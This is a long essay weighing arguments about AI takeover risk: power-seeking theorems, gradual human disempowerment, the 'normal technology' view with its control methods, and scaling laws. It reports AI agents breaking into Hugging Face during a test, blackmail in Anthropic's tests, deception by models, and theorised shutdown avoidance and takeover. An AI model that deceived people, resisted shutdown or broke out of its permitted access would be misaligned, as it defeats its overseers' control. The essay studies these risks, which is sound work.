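Turner and colleagues stated that their results do not prove that superintelligent agents will seek power. The theorems cover perfect plans in finite environments, and trained systems rarely find perfect plans. The counting behind the theorems treats every arrangement of rewards alike, whereas developers choose rewards on purpose. Having options is also different from having power over people, and Turner and colleagues only conjectured that far-sighted agents would gather resources at others' expense. Even in the model, the best plan does not always lead to more power. In one example, the move that leads to more power (3/4 against 2/3) is the best move only a third of the time.

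*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), which Turner wrote with Prasad Tadepalli, drops his earlier requirement that the system plan perfectly. It requires only that changing some setting, such as the reward, can redirect the system toward many different outcomes. But when Turner's dissertation, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), applies the theory to trained systems, it adds the condition that the prediction holds "insofar as learned policies optimize the reward function they were trained on". This is a large condition, because reward changes a model's habits during training but doesn't necessarily make the finished model aim at reward.

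Thorstad objects to the counting of states. He replaces the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that the agent can never leave, where it does things like count sheep. Dreamland offers more options than the rest of the world, so by the same theorem most reward assignments favour going there. If agents would in fact go there, developers have an easy way to make them harmless. They might not, because a sensible agent would see that all the sheep-counting states are much the same, but then the number of states is a poor guide to what an agent would do.

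*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) gives the third premise more support. It argues that there is truth in instrumental convergence, but that the idea predicts agents' behaviour better if they will have chances to gain absolute or near-absolute power. The premise is therefore weaker for the systems that researchers can test now than for systems that nobody has built yet.

### Is catastrophe the default, or only possible?

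Thorstad distinguishes three claims that people often conflate: that power is useful to many kinds of agent, that those agents would seek it, and that they would seek so much of it that humanity permanently lost control of its future. The third claim is much stronger than the first two. He writes that money would help with many of his own goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law.

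Yudkowsky and Soares make the strongest claim, that catastrophe is the default outcome. They argue that training favours systems that pursue goals, because such systems score better, and that developers cannot choose which goals result. They consider these goals "vanishingly unlikely" to match human values. They compare humanity to a person playing chess against Stockfish, a program far stronger than any human. An observer can predict that Stockfish will win without being able to predict its moves. The analogy explains why a conflict with a superintelligence would go badly for humans, but it doesn't show that a conflict would occur, since Stockfish tries to win because its programmers gave it that aim. Marklund and colleagues defend a conditional version, in which catastrophe tends to follow if a sufficiently capable system has a fixed objective that depends only on outcomes.

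Bengio's version is more moderate. He claims that a dangerous system could be built once people know how to build superintelligence, but he grants that this may never happen and that harm might not follow if it did. He argues that nobody has yet worked out how to align such a system well enough, and he asks whether people should take the chance before they have. He wrote in 2023 that no AI system was yet dangerous in this way, and he thinks safe designs are possible, especially ones that give a system little or no ability to act on its own.

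The moderate version is much easier to defend, because a critic has to show that at least one premise is false, not just find gaps in the proofs. But it also justifies less. A danger that nobody can rule out is a good reason for research and caution, but the case for the worldwide halt to large-scale development of general AI that Yudkowsky and Soares want depends heavily on how likely the danger is.

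### Drives, understanding and stable goals

Yann LeCun, another pioneer of neural networks, is the best-known defender of the view that a machine has no drives unless someone builds them in. Turner and colleagues cite him among those who think the concern comes from treating AI systems as if they were human. Bengio partly agrees. He writes that evolution gave animals a survival instinct and that developers should avoid giving one to machines.

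The usual reply is that a system does not need a survival instinct to avoid shutdown, because staying in operation helps it achieve almost any other goal. In the four-state example, none of the rewards is for survival, yet most of the best plans avoid shutdown. But this reasoning depends on the agent planning ahead. If rewards are random and an agent counts only the next one, it has no reason to prefer the choice that keeps more options open.

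LeCun's point that developers can leave drives out of a system also implies that they can add safeguards. They could, for example, give shutdown the highest reward, but an agent with that reward would switch itself off at once and be useless. Developers want an agent that works until someone tells it to stop and then stops without resisting, which is harder to specify as a reward.

Thorstad doubts that a system clever enough to be dangerous would misread its instructions as badly as the one in Russell's cancer story. He asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model he describes as far from the best available, what it would do as a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. It listed sensible strategies. When he asked whether it would infect everyone with tumours, it refused and gave moral reasons. This is a fair answer to stories in which a machine takes an order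 too literally. It is weaker against the second premise, which is about what training rewards, because a model can identify what people want without pursuing it. A model's chat answers are also limited evidence of what it will do with tools, as Anthropic's blackmail tests suggested.

Perhaps the most serious doubt is whether current models have stable goals. Thorstad mentions, without pursuing the point, that many versions of the argument assume agents that have goals and optimize them, and that this assumption may be false. Marklund and colleagues raise a related problem with their own theorem. Developers usually freeze a model's weights before releasing it, and a frozen model is not explicitly optimizing anything. It might still behave as if it were, and Marklund and colleagues leave open when that would be dangerous.

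Bengio argues that AI systems will acquire goals because competing companies and armies benefit from systems that act on their own. Language models had "little or no agency" when he wrote, but he cited Auto-GPT, an early program that turned one into an agent, as a sign of how easily that could change. Agents have since become ordinary products, and the ones that broke into Hugging Face kept working toward a test result over many steps. But persistence within one task is not enough to support the argument. Avoiding shutdown helps a system only if it has a goal that stopping would keep it from achieving. An agent with no further aim after finishing a job gains nothing by staying on, but one that carries the same goal from task to task might.

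## The view that human affairs could drift without any machine taking over

Other researchers think people could lose their say over economies, governments and culture even if no AI system ever has lasting goals of its own. In their account, companies, officials and ordinary users gradually hand work and decisions to AI, usually for good reasons, until what people want has little effect on what happens. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues give the fullest version of this view in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). The title is their term for this slow loss of influence, which they argue could happen even if every AI system did what its user asked.

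### Why institutions serve people

Economies and governments do a fair amount for ordinary people, partly because people make them do so by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. Kulveit and colleagues think a less visible influence matters more. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers, so an institution that badly neglects people harms itself. From this starting point, their argument has six steps.

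1. Economies, cultures and states serve people tolerably well, though nothing guarantees this.
2. They do so partly because people steer them on purpose, and partly because they cannot run without human work and thought.
3. If AI does the work, both influences weaken. A strike has little force if the employer can manage without the strikers.
4. Institutions already reward some harmful things, such as addictive products, and AI systems would pursue those rewards more effectively.
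5. Economy, culture and state affect one another, so trouble in one spreads to the others.
6. If enough of them stop serving people, humans lose the ability to command resources or influence outcomes, and eventually perhaps even to feed themselves.

The argument depends mostly on the second step. Kulveit and colleagues support it by citing the historian Charles Tilly, who argued that states became more responsive largely because they needed their citizens' resources. They also point to rentier states, which live on income such as oil revenue and can ignore their citizens more. This evidence makes the step plausible, but it doesn't show how much of a government's good behaviour depends on needing its citizens. Norway was a settled democracy before it found oil and has stayed one, but most Norwegians still work and pay taxes, so its example doesn't show what happens when a state hardly needs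 its people.

### A state that stops depending on wages

An imaginary country earns 100 units a year and taxes all income at 30 percent. AI then triples that income but does most of the country's work.

| | Before AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|
| Wages | 60 | 15 |
| Income from capital, by now mostly AI | 40 | 285 |
| Tax from wages | 18 | 4.5 |
| Tax from capital | 12 | 85.5 |
| Share of tax that comes from wages | 60% | 5% |
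| Extra tax if wages rise by a tenth | 1.8 | 0.45 |

Nobody in this country has lost a vote, and people may be better off. Workers used to keep 42 units after tax. If the government now pays out 60 of its 90 units in cash, they have 70.5 units.

The government would now lose little revenue by ignoring workers, but could lose a lot by ignoring the owners of capital. A training scheme that costs 1 unit and raises wages by a tenth used to pay for itself, but now brings back less than half its cost. A strike that stopped a third of all wages would once have cost the treasury 6 units out of 30, and would now cost it 1.5 out of 90. If the owners of a third of the capital threaten to leave, 28.5 units are at stake.

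The cash payments replace lost wages, but they leave people relying on a government that no longer depends on their taxes. Kulveit and colleagues call this a shifted burden, because people have protected themselves against a failing economy by depending more heavily on the state, just as the state has less reason to listen to them.

The example assumes a finance minister who cares only about the budget. Real ministers also want to win elections, and some want to do good. The example therefore illustrates a pressure on the government, but how far the government would yield depends on these motives and the other factors the example omits.

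Kulveit and colleagues describe a milder outcome, relative disempowerment, in which people stay comfortable while their share of wealth and influence shrinks. In the more extreme outcome, absolute disempowerment, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy until people struggle to afford necessities.

### How economy, culture and state push one another

In the economy, the pressure to rely on AI comes mostly from competition. A company whose managers check every decision is slower than one that lets AI decide, and people have less reason to learn a skill that AI will soon have. Wages might not provide an early warning. In one simplified projection that Kulveit and colleagues present, they rise at first and then collapse before automation is complete.

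Culture, which Kulveit and colleagues take to include beliefs and customs as well as art, has so far needed people to pass it on. An ideology that ruined its followers tended to disappear with them, which limited the damage. That limit weakens if AI systems write, recommend and even read much of what circulates. Kulveit and colleagues give the example of Sydney, a moody and sometimes hostile personality that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, newspapers wrote about it, and the text ended up in training data. Later models from other companies could then adopt the same personality after a few lines of prompting. Sydney did little harm, but it spread partly because models reproduce it easily.

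States depend on people who can refuse orders. Soldiers have declined to fire on crowds, and officials can use discretion when a rule is cruel. Obedient automated systems in their place would do neither.

These three may not keep each other in check. A government can regulate companies, but companies can use their profits to lobby the government, as tobacco companies did for decades. And a government that protects its citizens from manipulative AI-made culture gains power over what they see and hear.

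Two follow-up papers from 2026 add detail about how people might lose their place in decisions. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) proposes that institutions that chase whatever draws attention will come to see human deliberation as an expensive delay. Those institutions would then cut it, people would get out of practice, and eventually nobody could object. This is possible, but each step is a choice, and governments already pay for slow human judgment where they value it, as in jury trials.

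*Who's in Charge?* (2026) suggests that people working without AI will lose out to teams of humans and AI assistants before they compete with AI systems working alone. If the teams' work reflects different values from the work people would have produced by themselves, but the teams win because they are more efficient, those values spread. So human affairs could start to drift while a human is still involved in every decision.

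### Societies that get what they measure

In *What failure looks like* (2019), the AI researcher Paul Christiano applied the problem of proxy objectives to whole societies. Trial and error works well for goals that people can measure quickly. A campaign can try a thousand messages and keep the one that makes people most likely to vote for its candidate. It can't use the same method to help them work out whether the candidate would bring about the kind of society they want, because it can't quickly measure whether it has succeeded.

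AI makes trial and error much more powerful, so it widens the gap between how well people can pursue goals that are easy to measure and goals that are hard to measure. Christiano gives the example of law enforcement that has to reduce complaints and make people feel safe. At first this probably leads to better policing, but eventually it leads police to hide failures and suppress complaints.

People would notice many such failures and correct them. In a comment on the essay, Donald Hobson imagines traffic lights that learn to minimize jams by sending drivers round in circles, since a moving car doesn't count as stuck. Any city would fix that, but Christiano expects such fixes to become too complicated for people, who would hand the work to another system with its own measurable target. People might never all agree that things had gone wrong, because they really would be getting richer for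 a while, and a country that stopped using such systems would fall behind its rivals.

Christiano starts from a less favourable assumption than Kulveit and colleagues, that developers fail to build AI that tries to do what its users intend. But he said in the comments on his essay that he thought they would probably succeed well enough to avoid catastrophe. The second half of the essay is also closer to the fear of AI escaping control, because in it training produces systems that seek influence and behave well only until society can no longer recover from their failure. When the researcher Carl Shulman complained that readers had missed the robot armies this implies, Christiano agreed that they were an important part of that scenario.

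In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Christiano said people could not simply undo the changes later, because by then almost all the actors in the world would not want them undone, and most of those actors would be AI systems.

### Harms without a culprit

When nobody intends a harm, it is hard to say who should prevent it. *TASRA*, by Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell, uses an engineering method called fault tree analysis to sort society-wide harms by whose actions led to the harm, whether those people acted together and whether they meant to cause it. In one type of case, a product has a much bigger effect than its makers expected, such as a chatbot whose advice to "get some distance" from stress leads whole groups of friends to quit their jobs. In another, the effect is worse than expected, as when an email assistant learns that users like its suggestions more when it makes them anxious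 about offending people. A company may also see the damage and carry on because doing so is profitable. Two further types cover deliberate misuse.

Diffusion of responsibility, the type with no main culprit, is the closest to gradual disempowerment. A small real case is the flash crash of 2010, in which trading programs from many companies together wiped over a trillion dollars off US shares within minutes, before people reversed the damage. Critch and Russell's fictional case, the Production Web, is slower:

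1. Companies buy software that advises managers, and the managers let it do their jobs.
2. Companies that keep human staff can't match the prices of those that don't, so they automate or close.
3. Automated companies prefer to trade with each other because it is quicker. Mines, builders, power suppliers, hauliers and robot factories end up supplying one another, with no need for human workers or customers.
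4. Auditors can't follow what the companies are doing, and people depend on them too much to shut them down.
5. The companies use up farmland, water and eventually oxygen.

The last step is the weakest. Companies that don't need people might ignore them, and a government could protect farmland by law if its laws still had force. Even so, in 2024 Critch estimated a 50 percent chance that humanity would gradually hand over control in a way that ended in extinction, on top of other risks from AI. This is a personal estimate that he doesn't derive from the story.

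The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh is more concerned with how harms combine. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), she contrasts decisive risk, where a single abrupt event ends or cripples civilization, with accumulative risk, where many smaller disruptions weaken society until a shock causes it to collapse. In her scenario for 2040, automation has eliminated nearly 40 percent of the jobs that existed before 2025, fake videos have ruined public debate, and surveillance has destroyed trust. A cyberattack then cuts the power on three continents. Markets crash, and governments that no longer trust each other drift into war.

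Kasirzadeh acknowledges that people have survived the collapse of civilizations before, but replies that today's world is far more connected, and cites how quickly COVID-19 disrupted it. But the world recovered from the worst of that disruption, so COVID-19 is better evidence that a shock can spread than that its effects would be permanent. Her scenario also needs somebody to attack the power grids, so it is only partly about unintended effects. It ends in visible ruin, whereas in Kulveit and colleagues' account everything might keep running smoothly.

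The broadest term in this literature is structural risk, which comes from a 2019 essay by Remco Zwetsloot and Allan Dafoe. *Risk management in the Artificial Intelligence Act* (2022) treats it as one of three kinds of AI risk, alongside accidents and misuse. Kilian (2024), in *Beyond Accidents and Misuse*, defines structural risk as risk that arises from the interaction of AI with incentives, power and institutions. He distinguishes dangers that start in society, such as a race between companies that leads one to release an untested model, from dangers that start with an AI system, such as a recommendation algorithm that changes its users' politics. He also describes feedback loops in which the two kinds of danger make each other worse.

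Kilian draws a comparison with fossil fuels. Coal powered the Industrial Revolution, but it also polluted cities, warmed the climate and provided the means to move mechanized armies, none of which was the purpose of the first steam engines. The comparison explains the idea well but also exposes a weakness in it, because nearly every important technology has had such effects. Kilian notes that some researchers consider most AI risks structural, and a category that broad gives regulators little help in deciding which risks to tackle first.

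### Mechanism, speed and remedy

| | One system escapes control | Human influence drifts away |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanism | A capable system pursues a wrong goal and resists correction | Many people and institutions replace human work and judgment with AI because it pays |
| Speed | Possibly sudden | No sudden jump, but not necessarily slow |
| Remedy | Better training and tests, limits on what a system can do, central control of the most advanced projects | Monitoring across many sectors, taxes on AI income, rules that keep people in important decisions, international agreements |

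The process is gradual in the sense that no single step looks like the moment of defeat, but it could still happen quickly. Critch expected most of the danger he described to fall between 2030 and 2040. Christiano told Shulman that the time between things going wrong and an outright takeover might be about a year.

If developers learn to make AI systems perfectly obedient, the systems are less likely to escape human control, but companies and governments have more reason to replace employees with them, which may worsen the drift. Kulveit and colleagues point out that a controllable AI official is attractive to a state because, unlike a human one, it does not take bribes or defy its superiors on principle. Obedient AI systems used in place of soldiers would also not refuse orders to shoot.

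The remedies they propose start with tracking AI's share of the economy, separately from labour and capital, and how many major corporate decisions AI systems make. They also propose AI delegates that argue for people's interests, and limits on AI ownership of assets. But they regard limits on AI mainly as stopgaps, because companies have a strong reason to get round rules that cost them a lot of money. They say nobody yet has a concrete and plausible plan for stopping the process.

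### Do votes and shares still count?

The law would still give people the final word. Shareholders could dismiss an AI manager, and voters could dismiss a government that ignored them. Pensioners do little paid work, yet politicians court them because they vote.

Christiano replies that an owner can have the right to decide without knowing what the choices are. He imagines investors who try to use their profits to change the world, but whose advisers manipulate them into believing they have succeeded. Politicians who rely on AI to draft laws, and even to tell them what existing law says, would be in a similar position. Kulveit and colleagues also cite Beren Millidge, who points out that England's landed aristocracy had most of the advantages when the Industrial Revolution began but still lost power to entrepreneurs.

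Millidge's example supports only part of the claim. The aristocrats lost power to other people. If AI systems obey their owners, the most likely result may be that a few people have enormous power and the rest have very little. That would be terrible for most people, but antitrust law, taxes and wider ownership would be more natural remedies than technical research on AI.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts such a loss as permanent only if people have lost effective influence and have no realistic way to regain it. A parliament that approves whatever its AI advisers draft has lost effective influence, but the loss isn't permanent as long as its members could hire other advisers and vote differently.

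### Honest advisers and ordinary capitalism

AI could also make people more powerful. An honest AI adviser that is almost free would help a tenant read a contract or a voter check a minister's figures. Shulman argued in his exchange with Christiano that people with fairly well-behaved AI would immediately use it to build better-behaved AI, and to reverse much of the harm from technologies like social media feeds that maximize clicks.

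This objection is strong against Christiano's scenario, where people lose out because AI systems deceive them, but weaker against Kulveit and colleagues, who see the problem as one of bargaining power. An honest adviser would tell a company's director that her rivals are replacing their staff and that her company will go bankrupt unless it does the same. Even if every director got good advice, workers would still lose their jobs. Advisers would help more if they made it easier for companies or countries to agree on limits and check that others kept to them. Kulveit and colleagues recommend research on tools for bargaining and cooperation.

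A sceptic might say that this is just capitalism. Companies already lobby, officials already chase targets, and Hobson did not expect systems like his traffic lights to be much more powerful or worse behaved than modern markets. Christiano concedes that the early stages would look much like corporate lobbying. Kulveit and colleagues answer that earlier institutions, however cruel, still needed people and eventually collapsed if they failed to meet basic human needs, and that AI could remove this limit. Their reply depends on AI replacing people in nearly all work, because if the economy still needed a third of its workers, institutions would still have to listen to them. It is also hard to test in advance, because no society has ever run without human labour.

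In the most detailed critique, *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), the philosopher Jedlička argues that Kulveit and colleagues and Kasirzadeh treat technology as active and society as passive. He says they describe feedback that makes matters worse but none that slows the decline, and the societies they describe slide toward disaster without serious opposition. In his view, people respond to what they believe a technology will do to them, and they organize against it long before the predictions come true.

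He overstates this a little. Kasirzadeh's diagram of accumulating risk includes temporary recoveries, and Christiano expects popular movements for reform, though he doubts they would aim at the right things. But none of these writers says how much opposition it would take to reverse the process, so they cannot show that it would be irreversible.

Jedlička's alternative is also worrying, since he expects major social conflict over AI, perhaps before the most advanced systems exist. The timing could matter a great deal, because Kulveit and colleagues' own argument implies that people have the power to win if they resist while companies still need their work and governments still need their taxes.

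## The view that AI will stay under ordinary human control

Public resistance might stop people from losing their influence, but they would need time to organize it. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, think people have decades. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) makes the fullest case that people can manage even surprising AI systems by ordinary means.

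Narayanan and Kapoor call AI "normal" because they see it as a tool that will spread at the pace of earlier tools, and that people can control without drastic laws or technical breakthroughs. They do not mean that its effects will be minor, since the essay also counts electricity and the internet as normal technologies. In an interview with the writer Yascha Mounk, *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary* (2026), Narayanan compared AI's effect on mental work to the effect of earlier technologies on mechanical work.

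### Ability and power

A system's abilities are the tasks it can do, and its power is how much it can change the world around it. The chess program Stockfish is very skilled but has almost no power, because it can only output moves.

People who fear losing control of AI assume that more capable systems will gain more power and may then use it against people. Those who expect superintelligence doubt that anyone could keep power from a sufficiently capable system, so they put their hopes in alignment. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that abilities will probably keep growing, but they doubt that alignment can be relied on so heavily and want to limit the power that systems are given. This gives people more say in the outcome, because a company can decide whether a finished system may make payments even though it can't choose every skill the system gains in training.

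Narayanan and Kapoor therefore accept the first two of the four steps that the worry depends on, that unforeseen abilities arise and that systems sometimes do things nobody intended. They mainly deny the third, that such a system would gain a hold on important decisions, and they expect people to correct most of the problems that still occur. Researchers who consider emergent abilities an artefact of measurement deny even the first step.

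Narayanan and Kapoor also think people often compare AI with unaided humans when they should compare it with humans who use AI. Human biology has barely changed since prehistory, but better knowledge and tools now let people alter the climate, and Narayanan and Kapoor see AI as another such tool. They expect AI alone to beat people easily at only a few tasks, such as chess, where speed is decisive. They predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests.

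The prediction about persuasion is too narrow because it covers only persuading people to act against their own interests. Narayanan and Kapoor give little weight to a test in which an AI system persuaded people to give a £20 bonus to charity, since people often donate anyway. But a system that changed how millions of people vote would steer human affairs, even if none of them voted against their own interests.

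### Invention, application and adoption

News about AI mostly covers invention, meaning new methods and the abilities they bring. Somebody then has to build a useful product, and people and organizations have to adopt it. Narayanan, in slides also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, gives an example that starts with language models. The product is a code editor with built-in AI, and the early adopters are individuals who use it to make simple apps. People adapt more fully only later, in this case through extreme personalization.

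Each stage takes time. For nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station, electricity hardly showed up in productivity statistics. Factory owners gained little from it until they had redesigned their buildings around production lines and changed how they hired, trained and organized workers.

Practice is also slow when mistakes can cause serious harm. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, learned chess by playing against itself for a few hours. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop, in which better technology allowed more realistic driving, which produced better data. The process took over two decades because developers could not safely let the cars practise much faster.

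Narayanan and Kapoor had earlier helped compile a list of about 50 uses of software that predicts what individuals will do, such as commit a crime or mistreat a child. Most still relied on simple, decades-old statistical methods. One reason is that complex models can fail in ways that testing does not catch. Epic, an American health software company, built a model to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It seemed accurate in Epic's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, so in the tests it was partly detecting cases that doctors had already recognized.

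The case of Epic's model also counts against this view. Hospitals were already using the model widely when outside researchers measured how badly it performed. Caution slows adoption on average, but here it did not stop hospitals from using a faulty system on patients.

### Many kinds of control

Narayanan and Kapoor think that requiring a person to approve every action, which is how people often picture human control, usually fails because the person starts approving things without looking or a less careful competitor wins. They don't want to leave safety to the model's training either. They recommend methods that engineers already use, including some from cybersecurity and accident prevention. For an agent that pays a company's invoices, these could work as follows.

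| Method | What it would mean for the invoice agent |
|---|---|
| Least privilege | The agent can open invoices and make payments, but can't read staff email or change its own permissions |
| Circuit breaker | Payments stop automatically when the day's total reaches a limit |
| Reversible actions | Each payment waits a day, so staff can cancel it |
| Monitoring | Staff get an alert when money goes to a new supplier |
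| Escalation | The agent passes doubtful invoices to a person |
| Auditing | Accountants check a sample of payments every month |

None of these methods depends on knowing what goals the agent has, or whether it has any. Narayanan and Kapoor predict that more and more human work will consist of specifying what AI systems should do and supervising them in this way. Factory work has already changed similarly, from manual labour to monitoring machines. If they are right, companies and governments will go on needing people, contrary to the main premise of the argument for gradual disempowerment.

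Narayanan and Kapoor expect early trials to catch machines that take orders too literally. A robot sent to fetch paper clips "as quickly as possible" might ignore traffic laws or steal, and its owners would then switch it off and redesign it, long before anyone put it in charge of something important. A system that behaved well until it had power would pass such trials. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that researchers have already seen some deception in leading models, but they treat it as an engineering problem. They say developers can examine a model's internals, use other AI systems to detect deception, and put further safeguards around the model.

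They expect much of the pressure to control AI to come from the market, since badly controlled AI makes expensive mistakes. Among self-driving car companies, the cautious Waymo did well, while its more aggressive rival Cruise lost its licence and fell behind. They also discuss an exception, social media, where companies neglected the safety of their recommendation algorithms and neither the market nor regulators did much about it, partly because social harms are very hard to trace to a particular product. Many of the collective effects that worry researchers would be just as hard to trace.

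The essay also excludes military AI, on the grounds that much of it is classified and has its own dynamics. This is a large gap, because armies make some of the most important decisions.

### Resilience instead of restriction

Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to aim for resilience, a society's capacity to withstand harm and adapt to it. They contrast this with nonproliferation, which means limiting who can obtain powerful AI, for instance by requiring licences or banning models that anyone can download.

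Phishing, the use of fake messages to steal passwords, shows why proponents of this view put defences outside the model. A model asked to write a persuasive email has no way to distinguish marketing from fraud. Email filters, secure browsers and staff training help against phishing whether a model or a person wrote the email. Restrictions on models could also add to the danger by leaving everyone dependent on a few of them. In the 2000s, worms spread widely because so many computers ran Microsoft Windows, and a flaw in a dominant AI model could similarly affect every product built on it.

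Narayanan and Kapoor admit that making powerful AI widely available would make a superintelligence harder to contain, though it would also help defenders and prevent a few companies from dominating. They think the danger from superintelligence is speculative, in the sense that research might show the true risk to be zero. They compare it to the asteroid 2024 YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2 percent chance of hitting Earth in 2032, until further measurements effectively ruled out an impact. But nobody yet has a similarly reliable way to resolve the uncertainty about superintelligence.

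The journalist Derek Thompson accepted Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about jobs but not their argument about safety. He argued that AI is abnormal because its dangerous abilities can emerge without its developers knowing, and that this justifies extraordinary government powers. In their reply, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), they conceded that attackers do not have to wait for organizations to adopt AI. Safety from misuse therefore depends on whether a new ability helps attackers or defenders more.

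Narayanan and Kapoor think defenders can gain the advantage over attackers. Automated tools for finding software flaws have outperformed unaided humans for years. Although anyone could download these tools, they became important for defense, partly because defenders have better access to their own systems. Restrictions on AI models would gain little time, since freely available models were at most a few months behind the best ones. But Narayanan and Kapoor also say that the US government is bad at the patient, coordinated work that resilience requires, and that schools, hospitals and power grids are poorly defended. Their argument supports the claim that society could manage the risks, but doesn't show that it will.

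### What changed after the Hugging Face breach

Two months after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Narayanan and Kapoor responded in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents* (2026). They kept their framework but admitted three mistakes. They had paid too little attention to dangers that arise while companies develop and test models, and had been too confident that companies would take basic precautions. They had also underplayed how unevenly AI abilities develop, so they underestimated how quickly AI could improve in areas such as cybersecurity.

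The first mistake affects their argument most, because slow adoption protects people only if a system must be adopted before it can do harm, but the agents reached another company's computers during a test. The second mistake weakens their claim that market forces will make companies careful. After these concessions, their case relies much more on deliberate controls and laws requiring them.

Narayanan and Kapoor say that known methods would have prevented the breach, and that extra money would do more good if spent on control than on alignment. But they say control is not a solved problem and will keep up with more capable agents only if companies and governments invest enough in it. They want AI companies to be liable for what their agents do.

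Narayanan and Kapoor also see some support for their view that problems will appear gradually. The agents' misconduct became public while the agents were still bad at hiding it and far from causing serious harm, and the public reacted fiercely. They leave open whether companies will change as a result, and call this a test of their framework. However, agents that hid their misconduct well would be missing from the evidence, so it is only somewhat reassuring that the ones investigators caught were clumsy.

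They have not become pessimistic about everything. *At a glance*, their index of their writing, lists an August 2026 essay titled "AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research".

Jerry Kaplan, who teaches at Stanford University, was less troubled by the breach. In another interview with Mounk, *Jerry Kaplan on Why AI Won’t Kill Us All*, he said AI is about as likely to wipe out humanity as aliens are to land tomorrow. Mounk notes that Kaplan has at times argued that AI may already have reached something like general intelligence, so his lack of alarm does not come from a low opinion of AI's abilities. But his comparison is weak, because companies are trying to build more capable AI and none is trying to bring aliens here.

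### Fast adoption and direct access

The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes six claims in Narayanan and Kapoor's original essay, including that advanced AI will spread slowly and that control is enough without alignment. Opponents of the claim about slow spread can cite a survey that Narayanan and Kapoor themselves discuss, which found that 40 percent of American adults were using generative AI within two years of the first mass-market product. Personal computers reached 20 percent in three years.

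Narayanan and Kapoor reply that computers were expensive and that most people used generative AI only occasionally. In August 2024 it accounted for 0.5 to 3.5 percent of work hours, or 12 to 84 minutes of a 40-hour week for the average worker. People can also use AI often without giving it authority over decisions. Someone who asks a chatbot about a rash every week still decides what to do about it, whereas a clinic that lets the chatbot prescribe has handed over that decision.

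This is a good answer to anyone who measures AI's power by its number of users. But the figures for work hours are two years old. People can also give up influence while keeping their authority, as doctors do when they nearly always follow a model's advice but still make the final decision.

A more direct objection is that AI agents act on other software themselves, so their errors can do harm beyond a single conversation, as the Indian Express article *How 'rogue' AI agents became a 'warning shot' about humans losing control* points out. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026) describes several incidents in which models got past their restrictions and acted on real systems without specific authorization. A count of the decisions people had delegated to AI would have missed these actions.

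Narayanan and Kapoor can fairly answer that least privilege is meant for cases like this. But companies may not apply it, because an agent with access to more systems is also more useful. In 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor called letting AI handle larger tasks from start to finish an "ever-present temptation". They expected the risk of accidents to hold companies back, but it did not hold OpenAI back enough in July 2026.

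### Who is responsible?

Some critics of the AI industry think the main danger is what people and companies do with AI, and that talk of what machines might do by themselves shifts responsibility away from those people and companies. The Contrarian's *The Other AIs* calls superintelligent AI "the ultimate accountability sink". "Accountability sink" is the writer Dan Davies's term for something that lets people pass blame along until nobody is held responsible. The article adds that awe at AI's power attracts investors, and that a slowdown could give some companies more time to raise profits before going public.

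Sinha (2026) argues in *Artificial or ‘Super Intelligent’?* that both panic about rogue minds and utopian hype rest on broken metaphors, which "misdirect public concern". Prospect's *We’re all going to die, but not from AI* blames the industry for setting the terms of debate. It quotes the linguist Emily Bender, who lamented "how expertise is being constructed in this news cycle", in which industry insiders are readily believed while critics get little attention. Grossman (2026) argues in *The Plausible Techno-Dystopian Future* that the harms from AI are widespread and multiplying, but that they do not include a "digital demon".

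Narayanan and Kapoor partly agree. They think that if AI is a normal technology, inequality, mass surveillance, job losses and the decline of the free press matter far more than a machine takeover, and that these harms come from people and organizations pursuing their own interests. They write that their concern is "simply about the current path of capitalism".

The critics mainly deny the second of the four steps, that AI has effects nobody intended. They can accept that AI gains influence over important decisions and that people fail to correct the results, but they would say that somebody chose this and profits from it. This view is useful to regulators because a court can fine a company for giving an agent too much access but can't fine the agent itself.

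But an effect can be unintended and still be somebody's fault. A driver who falls asleep doesn't intend to crash but is still responsible. The critics are right that OpenAI should answer for the Hugging Face breach, but the company won't know what to fix until investigators find out why its agents behaved as they did. Blame is also harder to assign for collective effects, such as those of hiring software that many employers share.

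The argument about motives is weaker. A frightening prediction may benefit companies and still be true. People can be just as suspicious of reassuring predictions, and *AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026) suggests that Narayanan and Kapoor's essay is popular mainly because people would like it to be true. Fear of AI does not always protect the industry, either. The Contrarian itself welcomes that the latest alarm has more lawmakers talking seriously about regulation.

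## Can new abilities be foreseen?

The three views disagree about where capable AI will lead, but all depend partly on how much warning people get. If developers know what their next model will be able to do, they can restrict it, strengthen the defences it might threaten, or decide not to build it. So far, developers have been much better at predicting a model's average performance than at predicting any particular skill.

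### Predictable averages, unpredictable skills

Researchers call a model's average penalty for predicting the next word its loss. A scaling law is a formula that predicts the loss from the size of the network, the amount of training text and the computing power used. In its simplest form, it is

L(N) = (N/c)^α,

where N is the number of weights, c is a constant and α is a small negative number. If α is −0.08, a network with ten times as many weights has a loss about 17 percent lower, and another tenfold increase lowers it by another 17 percent. This works only if developers also increase the text and computing power. The loss can't fall to zero either, because nobody can fully predict what people will write next.

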